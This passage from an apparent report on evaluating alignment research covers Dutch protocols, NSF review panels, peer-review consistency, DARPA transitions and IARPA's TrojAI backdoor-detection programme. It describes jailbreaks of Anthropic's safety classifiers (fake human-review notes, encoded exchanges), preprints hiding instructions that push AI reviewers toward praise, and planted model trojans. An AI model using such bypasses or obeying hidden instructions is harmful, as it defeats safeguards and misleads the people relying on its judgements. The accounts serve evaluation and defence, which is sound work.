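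ERiC recommends four steps. The research group states its mission, describes its contributions to society, and supports that description with a short list of indicators. An outside committee then gives its opinion. The indicators vary by field, and those for electrical engineering include staff exchanges, industry funding, joint plans with companies, and part-time professors from industry. All of these would be easy to adapt to alignment research.

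According to Spaapen's *The New Standard Evaluation Protocol 2015-2021*, the next protocol went further and was meant to give relevance to society as much attention as scientific quality. It also dropped productivity as a separate criterion. Groups had to show output, use and recognition for both quality and relevance.

Dutch universities are now at the end of the period covered by the *Strategy Evaluation Protocol 2021–2027* (2020), written by the national university association (VSNU), academy (KNAW) and research council (NWO). Every six years, each research unit writes a self-evaluation of up to 20 pages, with one or more case studies. A committee then visits and judges the unit against the unit's own aims. The protocol keeps output, use and recognition as its categories. Its examples of use include contract research and joint projects with partners outside academia, so financial and direct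 interactions both count as evidence.

A new version for 2027–2033 came out in March 2026. Upstream's *Research evaluation in the Netherlands to embrace open research information* describes the new version's basic philosophy as unchanged, with narrative self-evaluation, but indicators should now come from open databases where possible. Leiden University will start using the new version by 1 January 2027.

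Unlike the REF, the Dutch evaluations have no direct link to funding, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Netherlands* page. Departments use them mainly to improve. A Dutch group therefore has less to gain by exaggerating than a British one, though its reputation still depends on the committee's report.

### The case for recording interactions

Speed is the most obvious advantage for alignment research. An assessor can ask after six months whether a company has tried a new monitoring method, whereas a REF panel might not see the same work for years.

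The approach also requires only modest proof. Molas-Gallart and Tang (2011), who interviewed researchers at a Welsh university centre, argue that studying interactions deals effectively with the attribution problem. If an engineer emails a research group to ask for its code, and two months later her company describes a safeguard built on that code, the assessor has good evidence that the group contributed, but not of what the company would have done without the code.

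Assessing interactions helps small groups because interactions are more common than final impacts. A team of five might have 60 exchanges with users in a year, six of which lead to a change. The assessor then has six changes to examine instead of perhaps one policy success in a decade. However, if all six involve the same friendly engineer, they provide little more evidence than one change would, because they are not independent.

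### Objections and replies

The definition of a productive interaction requires a change in behaviour, so meetings alone do not count. However, the change can be harmful. Suppose a company reads a reassuring study and cancels a planned safety test. This could meet the definition, because the company has acted on the research and may sincerely believe that releasing a useful model sooner serves a social goal. The assessor would still have to decide separately whether cancelling the test was a good idea.

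Users may also gain too much control over researchers. In the Dutch health studies, ministries and companies that funded a large share of an institute's projects could dominate its research agenda. A ministry that pays for research usually has more influence over it than a patients' group does. Barker and colleagues concluded that which impacts occur depends partly on who has power in the network, and they recommended involving a wider variety of users and being open about who pays.

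Flattery is a related problem, because a user who commissioned a study has a reason to call it valuable. ERiC tells assessors to choose interviewees who are representative of the sector, and says users should judge the research by its relevance to the whole sector rather than by their own benefit. This advice is sensible but hard to follow if the sector has only a handful of companies.

The results are also hard to compare. Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 4* reports that both units and committees struggle with relevance to society, and that assessments sometimes focus on collaborations and sometimes on products and results. Dutch scores have also bunched together. Spaapen reports that the average rose from roughly 3.5 to almost 4.5 out of 5, and leaves open whether research had improved or people had learned how to get higher scores. All nine institutes of NWO, the Dutch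 research council, that were evaluated in 2023 were rated "excellent".

The usual reply is that the Dutch system exists to help each unit improve, which doesn't require a ranking. This is convincing for a university, but an alignment funder with 20 applications and enough money for five has to choose between them. The funder could ask every applicant for the same evidence, such as the three most important changes that users made and a contact who can confirm each one. Standardizing the evidence would lose some of the flexibility that makes the approach suit different fields, and somebody would still have to judge which changes mattered most.

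### What to record in alignment research

An assessor could start with the following list. The last column matters most, because the interactions themselves are only contacts.

| Interaction | Kind | Evidence that the user did something differently |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written with company staff | Direct and indirect | The company uses the method on a later model |
| Testing by a government institute before release | Direct, with access as help in kind | The developer fixes a fault or delays the release |
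| Shared tools | Indirect | Other teams run the tool and act on the results |
| Secondments | Direct | The host team still uses the method after the visitor has left |
| Funding | Financial | The funder changes its own practice as well as paying |

Joint papers are the easiest to count, since the first page usually lists the authors' employers, but they may be the weakest evidence. A company researcher can co-write a paper with academics without any product team ever reading it.

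Research inside companies needs a different rule. Barker and colleagues noticed that in many fields the same people alternate between research and practice, which makes interaction hard to distinguish from impact. At an AI company, the author of a safety method may also help to train the next model. An assessor could count only exchanges between the research team and the people who decide how the company trains or releases its models.

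### The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests companies' models. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of its work with the Institute and its American counterpart. In this relationship, the government testers are the researchers and Anthropic is the user.

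The testers attacked Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. They looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give forbidden help. The teams had direct contact with each other and indirect contact through technical documents. Anthropic also gave the testers access to safeguards before release, which would count as help in kind under SIAMPI.

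Anthropic reported two changes that are useful to an assessor. The testers found that they could get past early classifiers by adding false notes, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic fixed this. The testers also developed a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example.

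Both changes meet even the narrower definition of a productive interaction. The evidence for them is also more specific than most claims of impact, because Anthropic described each fault and how it responded. But Anthropic has an interest in looking open to scrutiny, and it mostly described the two governments' findings together, so the British share is unclear. Anthropic's own testers might have found the same faults a few weeks later, and nobody knows how many people would have used them to do harm. An assessor can therefore credit the Institute with contributing to stronger safeguards, but can't put a number on the harm prevented.

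### When the user is also the source of the risk

In alignment research, the company that decides whether to use the results may also build the systems that make the research necessary, whereas the doctors who used the stroke trial did not cause the strokes. The same company may also pay for the work, employ the researchers and control access to the models. Its satisfaction with a project doesn't show that the project made its models safer, because the project may only have made them easier to sell.

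The approach could also penalise the most useful advice. Suppose one group shows a company how to make its chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, and another shows that the company should delay its next model by six months. The company adopts the first group's method and ignores the second group's advice. Only the first group has had a productive interaction, even if a delay would have prevented far more harm.

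Researchers can sometimes resist this pressure. Barker and colleagues found that Dutch computer scientists would walk away from a partner that imposed unacceptable conditions, such as a company that banned team members from certain countries. Walking away is harder for an alignment group whose experiments require one company's unreleased model. Some of the Spanish groups had worked with the same users for more than 20 years, often without a contract, so a lasting relationship does not have to depend on money.

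An assessor should record who chose the topic, who funded the research and who could stop publication, and ask what advice the company rejected. Regulators, business customers and rival developers can also judge whether the work was useful, although much of the evidence may be available only to evaluators with access to confidential company information. Changes that required the company to give something up deserve more weight. For example, a delayed release or an abandoned feature is better evidence that safety research influenced a decision than a new method that also made the product more popular.

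## Judgement by expert panels

Funders usually ask a panel of experts to judge whether the change a user made was good and whether the research behind it was sound. Most panels choose between proposals, but a retrospective panel meets after the funder has spent the money and reports on how a programme has done. The REF's panels are retrospective, and so was the National Academies' review of ARPA-E, an American energy research agency.

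### The Committees of Visitors

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has used retrospective panels, called Committees of Visitors, since the 1970s. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003) describes the 18 committees that met in 2001. They had between 5 and 25 members from universities, companies and government, met for one to three days, and reviewed 92 of NSF's 220 or so programmes. NSF spent about $471,000 on members' pay and travel, and its staff spent more than 11,000 hours on the reviews. Even if staff time is valued at $100 an hour, the total is about 0.14% of the $1.1 billion those programmes cost that year, compared with roughly 3% for the REF.

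NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template* (2022), completed by a committee that visited one of the agency's biology divisions, shows how a review works. The 13 listed members all came from universities, colleges or research institutes. NSF briefed them on conflicts of interest before they could open any files, which they were supposed to receive about four weeks before the meeting.

NSF has strict conflict-of-interest rules for panel members. It treats them as special government employees, who must stop work at once and tell an official if a person or institution they have ties to comes up. *Conflict of Interest Information*, an older NSF list of such ties, includes relatives, business partners and any institution that has paid the member a fee in the last 12 months.

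NSF then drew a random sample of the division's decisions over four years, stratified to include every programme and type of proposal. With some linked proposals added, the committee had 276 of 3,879 files: 90 awards and 186 refusals. Including refusals is an unusual strength, because universities writing REF case studies and assessors using the payback framework look only at research that took place, so they can't tell whether a funder turned down something better.

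For each question in the template, the committee answers yes, no, "data not available" or "not applicable", and adds comments. One question was whether reviewers had addressed both of NSF's criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. The division had checked 874 reviews, and all but three addressed both. On a yes-or-no count the reviews were nearly perfect, but the committee found that comments on intellectual merit were about ten times as developed as those on broader impacts, which many reviewers simply called "adequate".

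Members read about 20 files to decide whether reviewers explained their opinions properly. If two of the 20 had poorly explained reviews, the sample is so small that the true share among all files could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 30%.

The committee publishes a report, and NSF has to respond to it in writing. The auditors followed up 40 recommendations from the 2001 reports. Programme managers said they had acted on 24, and that the other 16 were either not feasible or already under way in some form. One committee wanted more high-risk projects, but managers replied that these would displace proposals with higher scores. NSF did not require anyone to document what happened after its written response, so the auditors had to rely largely on what the managers told them.

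### Judging the process and judging the results

A panel can judge whether a funder made its decisions carefully, or whether the research did any good. The two judgements can differ, because the results of research also depend on luck.

Committees of Visitors originally judged only the process. From 1999 they also judged results, because a 1993 law required agencies to report on their performance. Members had to agree on whether a programme had met NSF's goals and give examples of its successes. Asking for successes created the same selection problem as in REF case studies. Some committees did not answer the questions about goals, and the auditors criticised NSF for not making this clear in its performance report.

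According to NSF, committees were still commenting on results in 2008, but its *Core Questions and Report Template* (2014) covers only the process and the funding decisions. A favourable report from a recent committee is therefore good evidence that NSF treated applicants properly, but almost no evidence that the research had an impact.

Judging the process is still useful in alignment research because a panel can do it immediately, without knowing whether anyone prevented a disaster. A visiting panel could check whether an alignment funder understood the proposals it rejected, or whether it kept funding people it had personal ties to.

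### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, NSF dissolved 12 advisory committees, including those for biology and computer science, under a presidential order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The Committees of Visitors aren't on NSF's (2025) list, but they have generally been subcommittees of the advisory committees. According to NSF's account of the 2001 reviews, the advisory committees received the visitors' reports and the agency's replies. The agency's current description, *Committees of Visitors*, still provides for a review about every four years, but the outside body that would have noticed if a division ignored the recommendations may no longer exist.

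Future committees will also find it harder to work out why a proposal failed, because the files will contain less. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff, cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two, and allowed a staff member to write one of the two in rare cases. It also limited most panel summaries to five sentences. NSF made these changes because it had a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown and far fewer people to clear it.

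A 2025 report by the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, recommended inviting more reviewers from industry, venture capital and different parts of the country (NSF, 2025). In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the whole board, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

### How often two panels agree

Even a well-run panel is of little use if an equally qualified panel would have reached a different verdict. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) sent 150 NSF proposals to new reviewers, whose reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. They concluded that getting funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on luck, including which reviewers NSF picked.

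*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) reports an even worse result. Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and two reviews of the same application were no more alike than two reviews of different ones.

But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were probably all fairly good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that such a narrow range of quality makes agreement look lower than it is. Two people guessing heights by eye will agree less about a professional basketball team than about a crowd of adults and children. Similarly, the reviewers might have agreed much more if the set had included some very weak applications. This offers little reassurance to alignment funders, because their hardest choices are also between proposals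 that are all fairly good.

The best-known tests come from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and the second committee rejected half of the papers that the first accepted. Two committees choosing at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 11 acceptances, roughly half as many as the real committees did.

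The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the organisers had rerun the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) adds that being more selective would make the conference's decisions more arbitrary. An alignment funder that can support only the top 5% of proposals should expect its choices to depend a lot on luck.

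*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) tested whether reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers had predicted citations. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation among the accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting excellent ones. But a correlation is harder to detect when all the papers have high scores, which may explain why they found none among the accepted papers.

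The evidence on grants is more encouraging. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants. A panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after controlling for the applicant's record. However, a weak relationship can be clear across 130,000 grants and still be of little help in choosing among 20.

### How much better is one project than another?

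If one project costs ten times as much as another, a funder with limited money has to judge whether it is also ten times as valuable. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tested whether experts can make such judgements.

Six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, compared the value of 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. An app showed each researcher two documents at a time, and the researcher entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose its questions so that nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but it did not check that the ratios were consistent with one another.

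Suppose somebody compares three projects and gives the answers in the middle column.

| Comparison | Answer | Implied by the other two answers |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 times | 2 times |
| B against C | 10 times | 2 times |
| A against C | 20 times | 100 times |

The answers give a consistent ranking but disagree on how much more A is worth than C. If C is worth $1,000, then A is worth $20,000 or $100,000, depending on which answers the funder uses. A $50,000 grant for A would be a serious mistake if A is worth $20,000 and a bargain if it is worth $100,000.

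Sempere asked researchers to compare the value of documents, and many of their answers were inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one document was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. For one pair of documents, Gavin Leech's answers implied a ratio of 10 through one set of comparisons and 50,000 through another. To get a single value for each document, Sempere took the geometric mean of the values from the different sets of comparisons. For example, values of 60, 20 and 25 have a geometric mean of about 31.

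The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents, but not on how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's estimates spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), Leech's spanned 12.6, and the average span was 7.6. If each one's least valuable document were worth a dollar, Moorhouse's most valuable would be worth about $126,000 and Leech's about $4 trillion.

Sempere had hoped to turn the answers into a standard unit of research value, which forecasters could use to predict how a new project would rate. The results made this look premature. But the participants spent only an hour or two each, and some were unsure what "value" meant. One person might have judged Shannon's work by how much good it did in total, and another by how much sooner it arrived because of him.

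Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the answers and was more impressed. Moss assumed that each researcher had a definite value in mind for every document, and that each answer was a noisy reading of two of them:

ln(stated ratio of A to B) = a − b + error

Here a and b are the natural logarithms of the two values. A regression finds the values that best fit all the answers, and the typical size of the error measures inconsistency. For five of the six researchers, this error was between 0.86 and 1.04. An error of 0.87 means an answer is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.87).

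Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about 9, although he made a special effort to be consistent. Without four wild answers, his score would also have been 0.87. Moss advises people not to aim for consistency, because someone who bases each new answer on the previous ones repeats any early mistake, whereas independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

Moss measured agreement among the six researchers at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. The six agreed much more than the NIH reviewers did, but their task was easier, because information theory is obviously more important than a forum comment. Agreement would probably be far lower for 15 alignment papers from the same year.

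Even the combined estimate was very imprecise. Moss and Sempere both gave a value of 1 to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures fail when people use them as targets. On that scale, the 95% confidence interval for Shannon's work ran from 44 to 10,740. An estimate this wide is enough to rank Shannon first, but not to decide how much money his work deserved.

### Panels in a small field

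One of Sempere's researchers, Linch Zhang, had written two of the 15 documents. He valued one of them much more highly than the other researchers did, but his valuation of the second was at the low end. Overlap between evaluators and authors is hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people.

An alignment funder that wants its own committee of 13 visitors could struggle to find enough qualified people without conflicts of interest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 300 researchers to choose from. The funder has funded 150 of them, and another 50 work with people it has funded, which leaves 100. If one in five of these knows the subject well enough, and half of those are too busy, only 10 candidates remain. NSF has the same problem. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the agency finds it hard to recruit reviewers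 in small or fast-moving fields, and plans to start by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. Looser rules would make more reviewers eligible, but some of them would have a reason to judge the work leniently.

Formal conflicts are also the easier kind to detect. Two researchers may never have shared an employer or a grant, yet have learned the subject from the same few people and read the same forum every day. They will then tend to make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between panel members' errors, a panel of n people is worth only this many independent judges:

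n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of 12 whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 is as accurate as about 1.8 members with independent errors. Three such members would do better, but the 12 would look more reliable because they would agree with each other more often.

When a panel is drawn from several schools of thought, its average score can hide disagreement. If five members from each side of the dispute about work on today's models score a project of that kind, it might get five 1s and five 9s. The average is 5, the same as for a project that everyone considers mediocre. A funder should ask for the individual scores and the reasons for them, since the disagreement may be the most useful thing it learns.

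### Remedies

Inviting experts from outside alignment research can make a panel more independent. A statistician can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and a security engineer can judge whether a safeguard would survive a determined attacker. Neither needs a view on superintelligence to do so. Inviting foreign experts helps less than it would in a field such as marine geology, because the same companies and funders support alignment research in several countries. Some secret work also requires reviewers with security clearance, which further reduces the number of possible reviewers.

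However, outsiders may miss what matters. The 2022 NSF committee noticed that some reviewers mostly restated the proposal, and that programme staff had sometimes recorded that the reviewer lacked expertise. Funders would probably do best to ask outsiders narrow questions and have people who know the field judge how important the problem is, since funders at least know about those people's biases.

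Sempere suggests that participants make their estimates alone, revise them until they are more consistent, and only then meet to explain them to each other. This would prevent a confident speaker from shaping everyone's first estimates, but it would not help if the participants already shared a mistaken idea.

Another option is to pay reviewers and publish what they write. The Unjournal, a non-profit, does this for research in economics and related fields that it thinks could be influential. It doesn't publish the papers itself. Evaluators rate the strength of the evidence, the methods, the clarity of the writing and the relevance to global priorities, and give an uncertainty range for each rating. The Unjournal publishes even harsh evaluations, so readers can judge the reviewer as well as the paper. This would suit alignment research, much of which never goes to a journal. But payment can't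 make up for a shortage of experts, and in a small field a junior researcher may not want to criticise a possible future employer in public, even anonymously.

AI models could help with the shortage. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) set out to compare reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with The Unjournal's human evaluations of 59 papers. They planned to move on to papers whose human evaluations were not yet public, because a model might have seen the published ones in training. However, high agreement would only show that the model could replace a human reviewer, which the NeurIPS experiments suggest is a modest standard.

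Reinstein and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. In one from 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four models rate 1,220 economics papers. The ratings broadly matched the ranking of the journals that published the papers, but the models favoured authors from elite universities, and prominent men over prominent women. In another, Zhang and colleagues had models compare conference papers in pairs, much as Sempere's researchers did. The comparisons identified highly cited papers better than conventional ratings did, but also showed some bias towards established institutions.

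Conferences have begun to use AI in peer review on a large scale. At ICLR 2025, organisers ran a randomised trial in which an AI model sent reviewers suggestions for improving their reviews. About 27% of those who received suggestions made revisions. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones for every paper that reached full review. In the organisers' survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy.

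AI models can probably help an alignment panel most with judging accuracy, because they can check every proof and line of code, which few busy experts will do. Relying on them to judge which research matters is riskier. A funder that runs one model 100 times gets 100 reviews with largely the same errors, and by the formula above they may be worth little more than one review. Authors can also write to influence the model. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. In alignment research, the reviewer may also be a product of the company whose safety work it is judging, a conflict of interest that would disqualify a human.

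## Technical tests and adoption records at DARPA and IARPA

If researchers promise a measurable result, a funder can test whether they delivered it and rely less on a panel's opinion. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) often work this way. DARPA has developed technology for the US military since 1958, and IARPA funds similar research for US intelligence agencies.

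### How the agencies run and review programmes

Both agencies organise research into fixed-term programmes, which at DARPA usually last three to five years. A programme manager at the agency oversees outside teams from companies, universities and other laboratories. Managers have a lot of freedom but don't stay long, so a programme may outlast its first manager's time at the agency. Some programmes have phases with different goals. IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, first funded teams to detect hidden faults in AI models, and from 2022 also funded work on removing them. The teams had numerical targets, and separate organisations did the testing.

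During a programme, the agency's leaders check whether the work is on track. If a team promised a sensor that can spot a drone 10 kilometres away and it only reaches 4, the leaders can change the plan or stop funding it. After the programme, auditors and other outsiders try to find out whether anyone used the results. The sensor could pass every test and still go unused because the navy has no money to buy it. When results pass from the research programme to a user or another developer, defence officials call it a transition.

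### The 2015 audit of DARPA

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's technologies make this transition. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. It doesn't give a transition rate because DARPA had defined and recorded transitions too inconsistently for the auditors to calculate a reliable one.

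Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a research project on keeping algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted the project as a transition because it had gone on to further development, but GAO counted it as a non-transition because the programme had lost its funding. The Defense Department had no standard definition of a transition, so each agency could choose its own.

The choice can make a large difference to the rate. The table shows invented outcomes for 150 programmes.

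| What happened to the technology | Programmes | Success rate if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|
| The military or a company uses it | 45 | 30% |
| Another organisation is still developing it | 30 | 50% |
| Another organisation took it over, then lost the funding | 30 | 70% |
| Nobody took it over | 45 | |

An assessor could therefore use the same record to claim a rate of 30% or 70%. The rate also depends on which programmes the assessor includes. GAO's 150 programmes had all been completed, so a rate based on them would leave out any that DARPA had cancelled. If DARPA had cancelled 50 programmes in the invented example, including them would lower the 50% rate to 38%.

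In 2013, GAO reviewed other Pentagon programmes that help technologies reach users. These programmes reported an average transition rate of over 70%, but most of them take on fairly mature technologies, which makes success much easier. About a quarter of their projects went to organisations such as test centres for further development. Most of the programmes also stopped tracking projects after the transition, so, as GAO pointed out, they knew little about the technologies' eventual benefits.

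For the 2015 study, the auditors picked ten DARPA programmes at random and identified four factors behind successful transitions:

- The military or a commercial market wanted the technology.
- The programme belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.
- The researchers worked closely with the people who would take the technology over.
- The programme achieved clearly defined technical goals.

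GAO considered the first two the most important, and they were generally visible when a programme began, so a funder could use them to choose projects. But ten programmes are too few to estimate how much each factor matters. The first factor is also almost part of the definition of adoption, since nobody adopts a technology they don't want.

GAO recommended that DARPA assess its transition plans at regular milestone reviews, train its managers more and share more technical data. The Defense Department replied that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a programme and gave managers training suited to their projects. By 2018 DARPA planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

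DARPA's position is easier to understand for programmes that aren't meant to produce something the army can buy. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) gives the example of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which teams built robots for disaster response. DARPA's main aim was to advance robotics in general. Even if the contest improved robots worldwide, it could count as a failure under a narrow transition rate if no army unit received one of the competing robots.

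### Four perspectives on DARPA's record

The Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, had already tried to assess DARPA's record in a study that DARPA paid for. Richardson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, rejected the idea of a single score and used four perspectives instead:

- The number of transitions. The study found records of 124 unclassified products that had reached the military over 40 years, including about 50 in the 1990s.
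- The rate. Of 18 programmes that DARPA started in the fiscal year 1991, 12 had led to a transition, or 67%.
- The quality of the products, which covers how mature they were when they left DARPA, whether they became whole systems or components, and how much difference they made.
- Other factors, such as DARPA's duty to take risks, and changes in military budgets.

The Potomac Institute summarises the first figure as about three transitions a year and calls the overall record excellent. But Richardson notes that a year with one transition would look poor unless that product was something like the internet or stealth aircraft.

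The 67% rate is much higher than the study's industry benchmark of 18 to 25% for comparable development projects. However, 18 programmes are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. Nine of the 18 were also unusually likely to succeed, because they either aimed to put a product into military use or shared costs with industry through a consortium. Seven of those nine led to a transition, compared with five of the other nine (56%). Richardson found that products from 1991 had less impact on average than those from the whole decade, possibly because DARPA had taken fewer risks that year.

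Another possible explanation is that the investigators looked harder. Their earlier list of transitions from the 1990s included only half of those they later found by following the 1991 programmes individually. DARPA's records were poor, its managers left, and companies often did not mention that DARPA had paid for the early work. An alignment funder could likewise double its apparent success by hiring someone to search more thoroughly.

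Richardson counted a product if DARPA had played a substantial part in developing or applying it, and didn't try to divide the credit. The count is evidence that DARPA contributed to these products, but estimating what would have happened without DARPA would require a comparison group, such as the rejected applicants that researchers have used to study the energy agency ARPA-E.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

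TrojAI is the programme closest to alignment research. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but read one with a yellow sticky note on it as a yield sign. Ordinary tests reveal the trojan only if the testers happen to try the trigger. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly later, though the cause may be its training rather than an attacker.

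IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The intended user was an organisation that gets a finished model from someone else and can't check how it was trained. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main contractors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Four other organisations did the testing, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory.

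The final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, explains how the tests worked. The programme had a series of rounds, each on one kind of task, such as recognising images, answering questions or detecting malicious software. A typical round to detect trojans went as follows:

1. The testers trained a set of models and planted trojans in about half of them. They produced 19,264 models over the whole programme.
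2. They published some of the models for the contractors to practise on and kept the rest secret.
3. Each contractor wrote a detector, a program that examines a model and gives the probability that it contains a trojan.
4. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, on its own computers and with no internet connection.
5. The score appeared on a public leaderboard, and the team could submit an improved version about 12 hours later.

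The test is sequestered, meaning that the researchers never see the data used to judge their work. IARPA wanted software that worked without its developers' help, and if NIST had sent out the models and asked for answers, teams could have studied each one by hand. Sequestering made the test harder for the teams, whose research code often needed someone to watch over it.

Repeated submissions can also inflate scores, because a team that enters 50 slightly different detectors and keeps the best will probably choose one that was lucky on those particular models. For most rounds, the testers therefore kept a third group of models, the holdout set, to check whether high-scoring detectors also did well on different models.

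Researchers outside the programme could use the published models and enter the contest, although fewer took part than IARPA had hoped. Over time, the testers gave the contractors fewer practice models, from 1,000 in the first image round in June 2020 to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. Someone checking a real model will rarely have 1,000 similar ones with known answers.

### How the scores work

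At first, the main score was cross-entropy. For each model, the detector's penalty is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The score is the average loss, and lower is better. A detector that always says 50% scores about 0.69. In the early rounds the target was 0.345, which a detector could just reach by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time.

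This score penalizes overconfidence severely. A detector that is right about nine models out of ten and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47, which misses the target, while one that gives the same answers with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.33 and passes. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores even though their detectors found no more trojans.

The programme later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher probability of having one than it gives a randomly chosen clean model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But a detector that gave 91% to every model with a trojan and 90% to every clean one would also score 1, and a buyer with a single clean model would see "90%" and probably throw the model away. ROC-AUC is therefore a good measure of whether a detector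 can tell the two groups apart, but the buyer also needs to know where to set the cutoff.

For rounds on removing trojans, the testers used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (a − b)/a × d/c

Here a and b are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and c and d are the model's accuracy on normal inputs before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

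An attacker may be able to try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 19% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 88%. Fidelity is useful for comparing repairs, but a high value doesn't mean that a model is safe to use.

### What the tests found

Contractors developed two main ways to detect trojans. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is fast but works less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from a bad output to find an input that reliably causes it. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues thought it was arguably the more successful method in the contests.

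The detectors often failed on models from new rounds. The testers measured this by running detectors from three image rounds in 2020 and 2021 on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well in the second of these rounds but poorly on models from the first and third. Another team's detectors worked more broadly with each round, but overfitting to the details of a round remained a problem throughout the programme.

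Keeping the test models secret solved only part of the problem. Detectors often did better on the practice models than on the secret ones, a sign of overfitting. They did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams had apparently not learned the secret answers through repeated submissions. But the models within a round were similar, and a detector could adapt to those similarities without anyone cheating. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the specific dataset and do not measure a detector's general quality.

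Even a large test covers very few of the possible cases. For one image round, the testers estimated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, but they had around 300 to analyse. They couldn't easily make many more, because even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on an advanced chip.

The language-model round of April 2024 shows how a perfect score can mislead. The best entries from four teams each had a ROC-AUC of 1, but there were only 12 secret models and no holdout set. If half of the 12 had trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck probably doesn't explain the results. However, the testers included a model with trojans only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

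They later tried the four detectors on 12 models with weak trojans, whose triggers work less reliably. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. Weak trojans still matter for the same reason that partial repairs do, and they may be easier to hide because an attacker can plant them with fewer altered training examples.

The result was more encouraging in an earlier round on question answering, where the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the testers replaced the strong trojans with weak ones. The official tests contained only strong trojans, so nobody could have known from the leaderboards which round's detectors would hold up against weak ones.

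False alarms were another persistent problem, though some of them may have been partly right. A model can learn a bad shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. If a detector flags a model that has one, the testers count the result as a false alarm because they didn't plant a trojan, even though the buyer might well want to know about the weakness.

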